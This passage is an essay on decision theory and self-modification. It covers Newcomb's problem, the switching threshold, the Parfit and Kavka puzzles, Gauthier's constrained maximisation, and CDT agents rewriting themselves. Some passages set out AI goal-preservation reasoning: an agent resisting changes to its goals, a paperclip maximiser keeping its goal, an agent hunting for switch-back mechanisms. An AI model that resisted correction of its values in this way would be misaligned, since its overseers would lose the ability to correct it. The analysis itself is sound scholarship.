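# Can any decision theory be made to overwrite itself by promised rewards or threatened penalties?

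## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A decision theory is a rule that takes a choice situation, together with an agent's beliefs and values, and sorts the available options into those the agent may choose and those it may not. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Most of the literature applies such rules to choices about the outside world, such as which bet to take, which treatment to have or whether to carry an umbrella. An agent that can alter itself can also face a choice about the rule. Suppose someone offers it a large reward for switching to a different decision theory, or threatens a large penalty if it keeps its present one. The agent has to use its present theory to decide whether to switch. The question is whether it would, and whether for some theories no reward or penalty could be large enough to make it switch.

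A decision theory is distinct from an agent's decision procedure, which is the process the agent actually runs. The procedure may implement a theory well or badly. For example, an investor can sincerely believe in weighing every risk and still buy whatever a relative bought. Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own later procedure.

### Two ways to compute expected utility

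The orthodox theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), tells an agent to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × u(A and S)

Here A is the option, S runs over the possible states of the world, and u is the utility of doing A in that state. Utilities come from preferences between gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain or a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a utility of 40 is large or small only compared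 with the other utilities in the same problem.

The main dispute is over how to interpret "S if A". Evidential decision theory (EDT) interprets it as an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely S is given the news that the agent does A. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what A would bring about. The two interpretations usually agree, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, just as one toss of a coin of unknown bias landing heads is evidence that the next will too.

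Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, is the standard case. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

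Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose, and that utility is proportional to money. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking two is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one box. A causal decision theorist reasons that the opaque box is already full or already empty, so she assigns the same probability to its being full whether she takes one box or two. Whatever that probability is, she calculates that taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more.

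The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers tend to leave rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem happens to reward irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that a causal decision theorist can grant that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational.

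### What the incentive rewards, and what the agent gives up

The simplest incentive rewards an act. If someone pays $50 to anyone who takes the left-hand path, an agent who likes money adds $50 to the value of that path and does not have to change how it chooses. Newcomb's predictor rewards a policy, which specifies what an agent would do in every situation it might observe. The agent may need to change something about itself beforehand to earn the $1 million, but any procedure that leads to one-boxing will earn it.

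An outsider can also reward an agent for its decision procedure, regardless of what the agent then chooses. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A mother offers to pay for lunch if her child modifies himself to feel revulsion at eating animals, and she can tell when he is lying. Ordering a salad without feeling the revulsion would not earn him the lunch. The child compares the total utility of changing with that of not changing, and keeps eating meat. The post describes such offers as unlikely among humans, because humans can't easily rewrite themselves and can't prove that they have done so, but as something AIs might face on rare occasions. Some theorists count a problem as fair only when its payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do. They will object to the mother's offer, but the child must still decide whether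 to accept it.

"Overwriting" a decision theory can also refer to changes that differ greatly in depth. The narrowest replaces only the choice rule, for instance CDT with EDT, and leaves the agent's beliefs and values unchanged. A change of values can be far worse, judged by the agent's current values, because the agent may still maximise expected utility as before but work against everything it used to care about. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the usual reason to expect resistance, which is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He allows exceptions, such as when other agents have preferences about what its goals are.

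*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) says that a rational artificial agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current utility function. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to. It would normally keep its paperclip goal, unless somebody offered a great many paperclips for the switch.

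Beliefs are a less obvious target. An expected utility maximiser that becomes certain the red button pays a fortune will press it without any change to its decision rule or values, so an outsider who can install beliefs has little need to change anything else. All of this presupposes an agent that is part of the world it acts in, since otherwise nobody in that world could offer to rewrite it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent with a man playing a video game, who can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he does not exist inside the game. They find the assumption that the agent is outside its world throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

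An agent that changes its decision theory may later be able to change back. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man takes a drug to become irrational while a robber threatens him. The drug wears off, so he loses only what the change makes him lose in the meantime. An outsider who wants a lasting change must also ask the agent to give up its ability to reverse it. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that has changed its values and then devotes considerable resources to searching itself for a hidden switch-back mechanism, in case its earlier self left one behind. The LessWrong post also identifies a change to the self-modification system as the troublesome one.

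### The switching price

Call the agent's present theory T and the proposed replacement T′. Let V(T) be the value of carrying on with T and V(T′) the value of adopting T′, with the incentive left out of both. The agent works out both figures by T, from its present beliefs and values. Now add a reward of utility R that is certain to arrive if the agent switches. Switching is worth V(T′) + R and staying is worth V(T), so the agent accepts when

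R > V(T) − V(T′)

If the agent is certain to receive a penalty of size P for keeping T, the value of keeping T falls to V(T) − P. The agent switches to T′ when P > V(T) − V(T′), which is the same condition. The difference V(T) − V(T′) is the switching threshold. The inequality applies to decision theories the rule that Miller and colleagues state for utility functions.

Take V(T) = 100, V(T′) = 70 and an incentive of 40. The price is 30, so the agent switches in both cases.

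| | Value of keeping T | Value of adopting T′ | Agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Offer of 40 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Threat of 40 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The offer leaves the agent 10 better off than if nobody had approached it, and the threat leaves it 30 worse off, even though giving in was the better of its two options. Miller and colleagues observe the same thing about credible threats against an artificial agent's values.

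V(T′) is T's estimate, so the incentive needed to switch back from T′ to T can be quite different from the one needed for the original switch. A causal decision theorist evaluates a conversion to EDT by its expected effects. Once converted, she would use EDT to evaluate converting back, and nothing guarantees that the two evaluations mirror each other. The reward must also count as a reward by the agent's standards before the switch. A paperclip maximiser wants its reward in paperclips, and its later indifference to them is no objection by its present standards.

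The price can be negative. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits choosing itself when applied to the choice between decision theories. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and argues that the failure counts against them. For those theories, V stands for whatever quantity they rank options by. An agent with a self-undermining theory would switch to some rival without a reward, and might give something up to do so. Passing the test gives little protection against bribery, because it means only that the price is at least zero, and a large enough reward can still exceed it.

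### Promises in doubt

Promises are rarely certain, so an agent that assigns probability p to receiving the reward R switches when p × R exceeds what it loses by switching. If the reward is 40 and the loss is 30, p has to be above 3/4. Someone who makes a threat may punish the agent even if it switches, so its decision depends on how much switching lowers the probability of punishment. Suppose the agent expects a penalty of 40 with probability 0.95 if it stays with T and 0.3 if it switches. Switching then reduces the expected penalty by 0.65 × 40 = 26, which is less than the loss of 30, so the agent stays with T.

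An outsider facing a sceptical agent can try promising more, but this works only while there is more to promise. Put utility on a scale from 0, the worst possible outcome, to 1, the best, with V(T) = 0.9 and V(T′) = 0.3. Let the promise be one that, if kept, brings the agent all the way to 1. If the promise turns out false, the agent has to live with T′ at 0.3. It switches only if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.3 > 0.9

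which requires p > 6/7, or about 86%. No larger promise exists that could make up for a worse reputation, and nobody can bribe an agent that is already at the ceiling. Threats do better against this particular agent, because it has further to fall than to rise. If the penalty would take it down to 0, staying is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), and that drops below 0.3 once p passes 2/3.

Suppose an agent will overwrite itself only if the expected reward exceeds some threshold. If the value of a reward has no upper limit, then for any fixed probability p above zero, a reward larger than the threshold divided by p is enough. With a threshold of 30 and a probability of one in a million, any reward over 30 million is enough. But p may not stay fixed, because a sensible agent may find larger promises less believable. If its probability for a reward of size R never exceeds 20/R, then p × R never exceeds 20,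 and no promise can reach a threshold of 30.

These calculations rely on an assumption of expected utility theory called Continuity. Roughly, if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, then it considers some gamble between C and A exactly as good as B. Let A be switching and getting nothing, B not switching, and C switching and getting the reward. An agent that prefers C to B even slightly will then switch for some chance of the reward that is less than certain. Some people find Continuity unreasonable when A is death and C is ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

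### A rule that never changes

An agent could reject Continuity on this one matter by ranking the preservation of its theory above any amount of other goods. It would then have to sacrifice everything else for even the slightest reduction in the risk of losing the theory. Absolute moral prohibitions face much the same problem under uncertainty.

An agent without any special values can refuse every offer to overwrite its decision theory by following a cruder rule: never choose an option that alters this rule, and otherwise maximise expected utility. This rule is a decision theory by the definition above, since it sorts options into permissible and impermissible ones. So the literal claim that rewards or penalties could make *any* decision theory overwrite itself is false.

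The counterexample is easy to construct, but an agent that follows this rule can do badly. Under the threat of 40 in the earlier example, the agent ends with 60 when 70 was available, and under a threat of 1,000 it ends with −900. The rule must also specify which changes count as altering it, since learning from experience affects how an agent will choose later, and the rule doesn't prevent changes that somebody else makes by force. It escapes bribery only because it ignores consequences when the choice is whether to alter it. The substantive question is about theories that respond to consequences. Their followers treat adopting T′ as one more act and judge it by its results or, with EDT, by the results it indicates. For them the switching price is finite whenever V(T) and V(T′) are, and whether they switch depends on what anyone can credibly offer or threaten.

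## 1960 to 2001: becoming irrational for a reward or under a threat

A threat is useful only against someone who will respond to it, so there is little to gain from threatening a person who cannot understand the threat or doesn't mind the penalty. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An agent therefore has a reason to change its own decision procedure, because people who want something will threaten an agent that weighs penalties sensibly and leave a less sensible one alone.

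The incentive to switch theories in such a case comes from how other people treat agents who choose differently, so nobody has to offer a reward for switching. The philosophers who took up Schelling's point mostly agreed that switching could benefit the agent. They disagreed about whether a theory is self-refuting if it recommends that agents give it up, and about whether someone who switched for a good reason acts rationally in following his new procedure when it leads to disaster.

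### A robber and a drug

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) built a story on Schelling's idea, "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house where the owner hoards gold in a safe. The owner has phoned the police, who cannot arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The robber threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. Handing over the gold would not make anyone safe, because the robber knows the family could then give the police the make and number of his car. Refusing is no better, since the robber may well kill one child to prove that he means it.

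The owner has a drug at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he reels about the room, saying that he loves his children, so please kill them. The robber tries torture, and the owner cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on. Nothing the robber does will now get the safe open, so he can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill anybody, since a man in this state is unlikely to write down the robber's number plate.

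The owner might hurt himself or the children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and this risk is small compared with the one he has escaped. Parfit concludes that on any plausible theory of rationality it is rational to drink the drug, although the acts that follow are very irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it against the seemingly obvious principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. The owner would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but it is still irrational for him to beg for more torture.

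### Theories that recommend their own removal

Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. On this theory, an act is irrational if the person believes it will be worse for him. Under risk, the theory recommends the act with the greatest expected benefit to him. Parfit calls a person "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

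Such a person can do badly without making any mistakes. Suppose his car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around stops. He offers her a large reward for taking him home, but he has no money with him and would have to pay when they arrive. He also can't lie convincingly. Both know that once he is home, paying will be a pure loss to him, and that he never accepts a pure loss, so she doesn't believe his promise and drives on. Parfit argues that he can't solve this by deciding in the desert to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

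Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives him leads him to achieve them less well. The Self-interest Theory is indirectly self-defeating for the stranded driver, and Parfit thinks the same is true for most people during most of their lives. He denies that the theory therefore fails in its own terms. It gives people the aim of having a good life, and being rational is not a further aim unless it is part of what makes someone's life good. Under the theory, the driver should therefore stop being never self-denying and become trustworthy if he can, and he would be irrational to refuse. If he refuses and spends another night in the desert, the theory is no more to blame than a doctor whose patient dies after ignoring advice to move to a healthier climate.

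Someone who takes the advice will later do things that the theory condemns. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who wants above all that her books be as good as possible. She works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her and her life would be worse overall. Kate accepts the Self-interest Theory and measures her interests by happiness, so she regards her overwork as irrational. She is somewhat complacent about it, because ridding herself of the desire behind it would be irrational too. Parfit accepts that she cannot satisfy the theory at every point, since the man with the robber in his house is in the same position. He acts irrationally if he doesn't drink the drug, and also after he has drunk it.

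The change may have to include a person's beliefs about rationality. Suppose that people cannot keep promises that are against their interests unless they believe that keeping them is rational, and that lie detectors have become so cheap and accurate that nobody can fake this belief. Each person would then benefit from replacing their belief in the Self-interest Theory with belief in a revised version that makes an exception for promises. This is hard to do on purpose. A man who has a hypnotist convince him that he is healthy cannot keep the belief if he remembers the appointment, so the hypnotist would also have to remove the memory.

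If a theory recommended such a conversion to everyone, and everyone managed it, nobody would believe the theory any more. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing. He distinguishes this from being self-defeating, because each person who followed the advice would have made his own life go better, which is all the Self-interest Theory requires. A self-effacing theory is self-undermining in Pettigrew's sense, because it recommends a different theory when used to choose between theories. Pettigrew counts this against a theory. Parfit grants that people would naturally want the best theory of rationality to recommend itself, and that the truth would otherwise be depressingly convoluted, but he sees no reason to assume that the best theory must do so.

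His position is easier to accept when other people cause the trouble. The stranded driver loses only because his neighbour can read his intentions. How well the driver's theory serves him therefore depends on the people he meets, and it is hard to see why its correctness should depend on them too.

### A million dollars for an intention

The man with the robber in his house was lucky to have a drug. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an incentive that may be useless to someone without one. An eccentric billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but wouldn't endanger his life or have any lasting effects. The billionaire will pay him $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. He doesn't have to drink it to be paid, and he is free to change his mind once he has the money.

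Suppose that the man would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. His payoffs are then:

| | Drinks the toxin | Does not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend at midnight to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

Intending to drink makes him $1,000,000 better off whether or not he drinks, and leaving the vial alone makes him $10,000 better off whatever he intended. He would therefore like to intend to drink and then not do it, the outcome in the top right-hand corner. But he knows at midnight that by the next afternoon the billionaire will already have paid or not paid, so drinking can bring him nothing except pain. If he expects to choose sensibly, he expects not to drink, and, like the driver in the desert, he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

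A larger prize would not help. A billion dollars would give him a stronger motive to intend to drink, but it would not change his choice in the afternoon. The switching price measures whether an agent has a motive to switch, and this man has an enormous motive but no way to act on it. A promise of $1,000,000 for *drinking* the toxin would cause no difficulty, because it would give him a reason to drink, and the intention would follow.

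Now suppose that the billionaire lets him take a pill that installs the intention. Taking the pill is an ordinary choice, which he can make by comparing the consequences. If the intention lasts until the afternoon, he will drink the toxin and be $990,000 better off, and if it fades at noon, he will keep the whole million. By his old theory, he should take the pill in both cases, even at a high price, although drinking the toxin would still mean a day of pain for no benefit.

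Such a pill would probably have to change more than the man's intention. If he kept his old desires and his old way of choosing, he could reconsider as soon as the money arrived, and he would drop the plan. To make him follow through, the pill would have to give him a desire to drink, a false belief about what drinking would achieve, or a rule of carrying out any intention he had gained by forming. David Gauthier and his critics argued largely about whether a rational person could make one of these changes without a pill, and Gauthier proposed changing the rule.

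### The constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier aimed to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when one could gain by breaking them. He worked with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

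In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the best expected results. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with anyone he expects to keep it too, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 2 each, while two straightforward maximisers get 1 each.

It would be better still to seem constrained and to defect in secret. Gauthier's defence was that people are translucent, meaning that they cannot always hide their real intentions when they negotiate. How translucent they have to be depends on the payoffs and on who else is about. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for his own kind and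 cooperates with a cheat. In all other encounters both parties defect. With the payoffs above, a constrained maximiser expects

r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q)

and a straightforward maximiser expects

r(1 + 2q) + (1 − r)

The constrained disposition has the higher expected payoff when

p/q > 1 + 1/r

Constrained maximisers must recognise one another more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as often if only a tenth is. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, points out that this is an empirical premise, and that it may fail for particular people, depending on how well they deceive others and what situations they are likely to meet. Gauthier later gave up the claim that people could not deceive each other, and argued that sincere promising was worth more to them than successful cheating.

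Where the condition holds, a straightforward maximiser who could choose his own disposition would choose to become a constrained one. This is like the case of the stranded driver, and Parfit does not dispute it. Gauthier also claimed that the constrained maximiser's acts are rational, including cooperating when he could have defected and got 3. Darwall calls the step from disposition to act the "Inheritance Principle". *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* reconstructs this step in Gauthier's early work as resting on the premise that if people have acquired a disposition because they reasonably believed that acquiring it would make their lives go better, it is rational for them to act on it.

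The premise is attractive to anyone facing the billionaire because accepting it lets him form the intention without a pill. He can reason at midnight that the disposition to carry out profitable intentions is worth acquiring, that drinking would therefore be rational, and that he will drink. Gauthier made a similar claim about nuclear deterrence. He thought that nobody could intend to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational.

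### The threat-ignorer's coconut

To test the premise, Parfit used an example that he later called "Your Fatal Threat". Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that would destroy the island, and he turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when doing so would be worse for him. He makes the other man his slave by regularly threatening to explode the bomb. The slave would not be helped by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number.

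The slave's remedy is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows that ignoring them will be worse for him. The master sees the change and stops making threats, because he knows that they would now fail and that he would then have to blow them both up. The slave has taken a small risk and almost certainly gained his freedom. But one day the master forgets and, out of habit, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the former slave has just picked. The former slave ignores the threat and keeps the coconut, and the master carries out the threat, killing them both.

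He had acquired his disposition reasonably and for gain, so by Gauthier's premise his refusal was rational. Gauthier at first accepted this. Parfit thinks the refusal was plainly irrational, because the man knew that it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. The man could have adopted a less crude disposition, to ignore threats except when that would be fatal, but Gauthier observed that any such qualification might have made the disposition less valuable in advance. A master with a bomb makes only fatal threats, so a slave who gave in to those would have stayed a slave. Many have since defended refusing threats as a settled policy. Parfit's example is compatible with the policy having been worth adopting, since it concerns only the one occasion on which the policy has failed and the agent knows it.

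Gauthier revised the premise so that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it *did* make one's life go better. When the master makes his threat, the threat-ignorer learns that becoming one was a mistake, so he may hand over the coconut.

Parfit replied by adding to the story. Suppose the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition was then good for him overall, so the revised premise again requires him to keep the coconut and die. It does so even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach and he would soon be free if he gave in. Parfit allows that staying faithful to a disposition that has served one well has some appeal in the case of promises, but he sees none in dying for a habit of ignoring threats because it once saved one's life.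 Gauthier would also have to agree that the man should now try to lose the habit, and if keeping it would be irrational, it is hard to see why acting on it must be rational.

Gauthier could retreat further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is making one's life go better *now*. This deals with the coconut case, but it no longer supports keeping the promises he set out to defend. Being trustworthy benefits a person while people are negotiating and deciding whom to trust. Later, he may have a chance to break a promise quickly and in secret. If he could stop being trustworthy for just that long, he would gain by doing so, and under this version it would be rational for him to break his word.

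The robbery case is a problem even for this version. Gauthier said that the drugged man's antics are rational on any view, because they are useful in convincing the robber that threats are pointless. In response, Parfit altered the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does, and nothing the man does afterwards has any good effect. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational because they come from a state that it is in his interests to be in. But the man is trying to frustrate his own aims, and even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve them.

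Darwall had read Gauthier's principle as being about dispositions to choose in accordance with a principle of conduct, which a man who has drugged himself isn't following. This reading would have let Gauthier agree with Parfit about the robbery, but in his later reply to Parfit he called both the drugged state and the acts rational. Darwall's restriction would have served him better there, but it doesn't help with the case of the threat-ignorer, who is still following a clear principle when he ignores the threat and the bomb goes off.

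Gauthier also argued from deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating against a nuclear attack, the actions necessary to that policy cannot be irrational. The philosopher David Lewis had accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that it would be rational to do it. Parfit agrees with Lewis. The policy works through the intention, because the enemy responds to the intention. When a disposition that is good for someone leads him to acts that are bad for him, the acts are side effects, and he can accept them for the sake of the disposition without thinking them rational.

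### Changing the desires and keeping the rule

By 1994 Gauthier no longer defended carrying out threats that had failed. In "Assure and Threaten" he permits an intention only if the agent expects to be better off forming it *and* carrying it out than never forming it. Keeping a promise passes this test when the other person has already kept his. Retaliating after a nuclear attack fails it, since the agent would have been better off never having made the threat. The test also makes it rational to drink the toxin, because a man who intends to drink it and does so has $990,000, while a man who never forms the intention has nothing.

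In a later manuscript, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh argues that both of Gauthier's theories suffer from a "reversion problem". Gauthier's agent changes his way of choosing because the change serves his desires, but he keeps the same desires. Once the other party has responded, those desires favour changing back. In the toxin case, the money is in the bank by morning, and the most profitable disposition is then not to drink the toxin. Because the agent and everyone else can foresee this, the original commitment is worthless.

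MacIntosh's remedy is for the agent to change his preferences but keep his principle of choice, which is always to maximise on the desires he has when he acts. If committing himself now to act against his desires later would serve those desires, he replaces them with ones that the later act would satisfy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he comes to care more about keeping his promise than about shortening his time in jail. MacIntosh's other main case is the head of a superpower who wants as little harm as possible to anyone, but can deter an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. She comes to prefer retaliating if the enemy attacks anyway, which is unlikely, and her desires otherwise stay the same. She maximises at both steps, since adopting this preference best serves her old desires and retaliating would best serve her new ones.

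Once the commitment has had its effect, changing back would be a loss by her new desires. She would change back only if she found that her reasons for committing had been mistaken, for instance because her enemy could never have been deterred, or if her new desires gave her reason to change again. The man with the toxin could use the same method to come to want to drink it, given the deal, more than he wanted to avoid a day's illness. He could then intend to drink, collect the money, and drink without feeling that he had made a mistake.

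Darwall had made a similar point in 1986. He argued that if a theory requires people to satisfy their preferences, whatever those are, someone who strongly prefers to keep agreements can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma while maximising in the ordinary way. Gauthier therefore did not need to replace the theory. Darwall added that a follower of the Self-interest Theory cannot use this reasoning, because he must do what makes his life go best over time, whatever he prefers at the moment.

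MacIntosh says a pill or a hypnotist could change an agent's desires, but he thinks a fully rational agent would not need one. Such an agent's desires would change by themselves when the change was useful, as a rational person's beliefs change when new evidence arrives. This comparison is the weakest part of the proposal. Evidence changes a rational person's belief because it bears on whether the belief is true, but a reward for wanting something does not bear on whether the thing is worth wanting. MacIntosh can answer that, in the view he and Gauthier start from, which goes back to Hume, no desire is correct or incorrect, so usefulness is the only standard left. That answer will not persuade someone who thinks some aims are objectively good.

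MacIntosh argues against such a person that any theory with a fixed aim contradicts itself. The theory requires acts that serve the aim and forbids intentions to act against it. It therefore both requires and forbids an act, such as going to a brainwasher, that would serve the aim by installing a forbidden intention. This argument works against a theory that contains the ban on intentions, but Parfit's Self-interest Theory doesn't contain it. Parfit's theory recommends acquiring a useful disposition and later condemns some of the acts that result. Darwall defends Parfit's consistency by pointing out that acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts.

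If MacIntosh is right about rational agents, incentives of this kind change their values but not their decision theory. This may be little comfort to the agents, because anyone who wants one to pursue a particular aim need only make adopting that aim serve its present aims. The agent's desires will then change without any technology. This would satisfy people who care about what the agent will do, such as a partner in an agreement or an enemy with missiles. It would not satisfy a patron who pays people to stop maximising, because the agent would still be a maximiser, only with new desires.

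### Being paid to believe a theory

Gauthier's case for constrained maximisation originally had a second part. He began from the ordinary theory that it is rational to do what is best for oneself. He argued that, by this theory, people should come to accept his own theory instead because they would be better off, and he concluded that his theory was the true one. In the same paper, finished in 1994 and published in 2001, Parfit repeats an objection that the philosopher Shelly Kagan had suggested to him. The two theories are incompatible, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. That implication therefore doesn't support Gauthier's theory in either case.

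Darwall offers Gauthier a better argument, which begins with an account of a fully rational person rather than with the ordinary theory of rational acts. It counts an act as rational if such a person's principles would lead to it, so Parfit can't appeal to any independent fact about which acts are rational. But Darwall then points out that, on Gauthier's account, a rational person's dispositions are those that serve his desires as well as any could. If serving his desires is enough to make a disposition rational, it is not clear why it shouldn't be enough to make an act rational, and that leads back to the ordinary theory.

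Gauthier could still say, without relying on the ordinary theory, that it is in people's interests to believe his own theory. Parfit replies that this gives them a practical reason to have the belief, not evidence that it is true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards beliefs about rationality, and had conceded that people might then do well to hold false ones. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. It could be well worth acquiring that belief, by hypnosis if necessary, but it would still be false. One person might also gain by holding a belief about rationality while another gained by holding its opposite, and they could not both be right.

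The same holds for decision procedures. A large enough payment gives an agent a good reason to adopt a procedure, however bad it is at everything else, but the payment is no evidence that the procedure's choices will be rational. Nor does the agent's abandoning its old theory count against that theory, which may have been right to recommend accepting the offer. Followers of a rule against ever altering oneself would keep to it whatever bribe they were offered, but that is no reason to believe the rule.

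## 1982 to 2018: what causal decision theory would turn itself into

Parfit's robber and Kavka's billionaire each appear once, and the man who meets them needs to change only enough to get through that encounter. In his 1982 paper "Causal Decision Theory", the philosopher Brian Skyrms considered the more general case of someone who expects a long series of decisions and asks which rule to use for all of them. Choosing a rule is itself a decision, so a sufficiently general rule can be applied to it. Skyrms observed that a rule will sometimes recommend a conflicting rule for the series, and will sometimes be "self-recommending", a term Pettigrew later built his tests on.

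Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, made this precise. A decision problem consists of an agent's probabilities, utilities and available acts, and a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every such problem. Anyone who follows a decision rule carries out some comprehensive strategy. The rule can also rank all the strategies by the utility the agent now expects from acting on each. It is self-recommending if the strategy its follower would carry out is among those it ranks highest.

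Some failures of this test don't come from a flaw in the decision rule. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better to bet on heads regardless than to follow her later beliefs. Similar failures arise when someone expects her values to change, or when an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar but can't rely on herself not to drink. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep their utilities and stick to their rule, but both CDT and EDT can still fail the test for these agents.

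### A change that needs no bribe

Newcomb's problem gives a CDT agent a reason to change its decision theory, if the agent considers changing before the predictor examines it. Suppose it learns that a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 will examine it next week. If it keeps CDT, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it becomes an agent that takes one box, it can expect $990,000. Because the predictor hasn't examined it yet, changing would help cause the box to be full, which is a benefit under CDT. The switching price, V(T) − V(T′), is therefore $11,000 − $990,000 = −$979,000. The agent needs no reward to change and would itself pay up to $979,000 for the means to do so, or $9.79 million if it expected ten such encounters.

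One-boxers can expect more money than two-boxers even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor's accuracy is p, a one-boxer can expect p × $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger once p exceeds 0.5005.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, pointed out that programs with free access to their own source code can easily commit themselves. A program that would take both boxes will rewrite itself to take only one if it considers in advance that it might meet the predictor. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on a website of technical explanations, describes a clumsier method, in which a CDT agent pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes the second box. Once the predictor has left, the same agent would pay another $100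 to make the assistant go away. CDT recommends both payments. Rewriting itself would spare the agent the second payment, because it would no longer follow CDT.

Causal decision theorists can accept all this. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosopher James Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000. She wishes she were the type of person who refuses it, like the rich Irene, because that type gets better options. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which Rachel could simply make herself.

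### The rule that CDT would write

An agent that expects to meet many predictors in problems it can't foresee needs a general rule. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, worked out which rule CDT would choose. In their example, a CDT agent must play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs Gauthier's maximisers faced. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Somebody copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

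At time 1, CDT recommends a rewrite that will make the agent cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses this chance, CDT recommends no change at time 3, because by then neither copy can affect the other. Each assigns some probability p to the other cooperating, so it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. The two are identical programs and certain to make the same choice, but CDT does not count this connection because it is logical, not causal.

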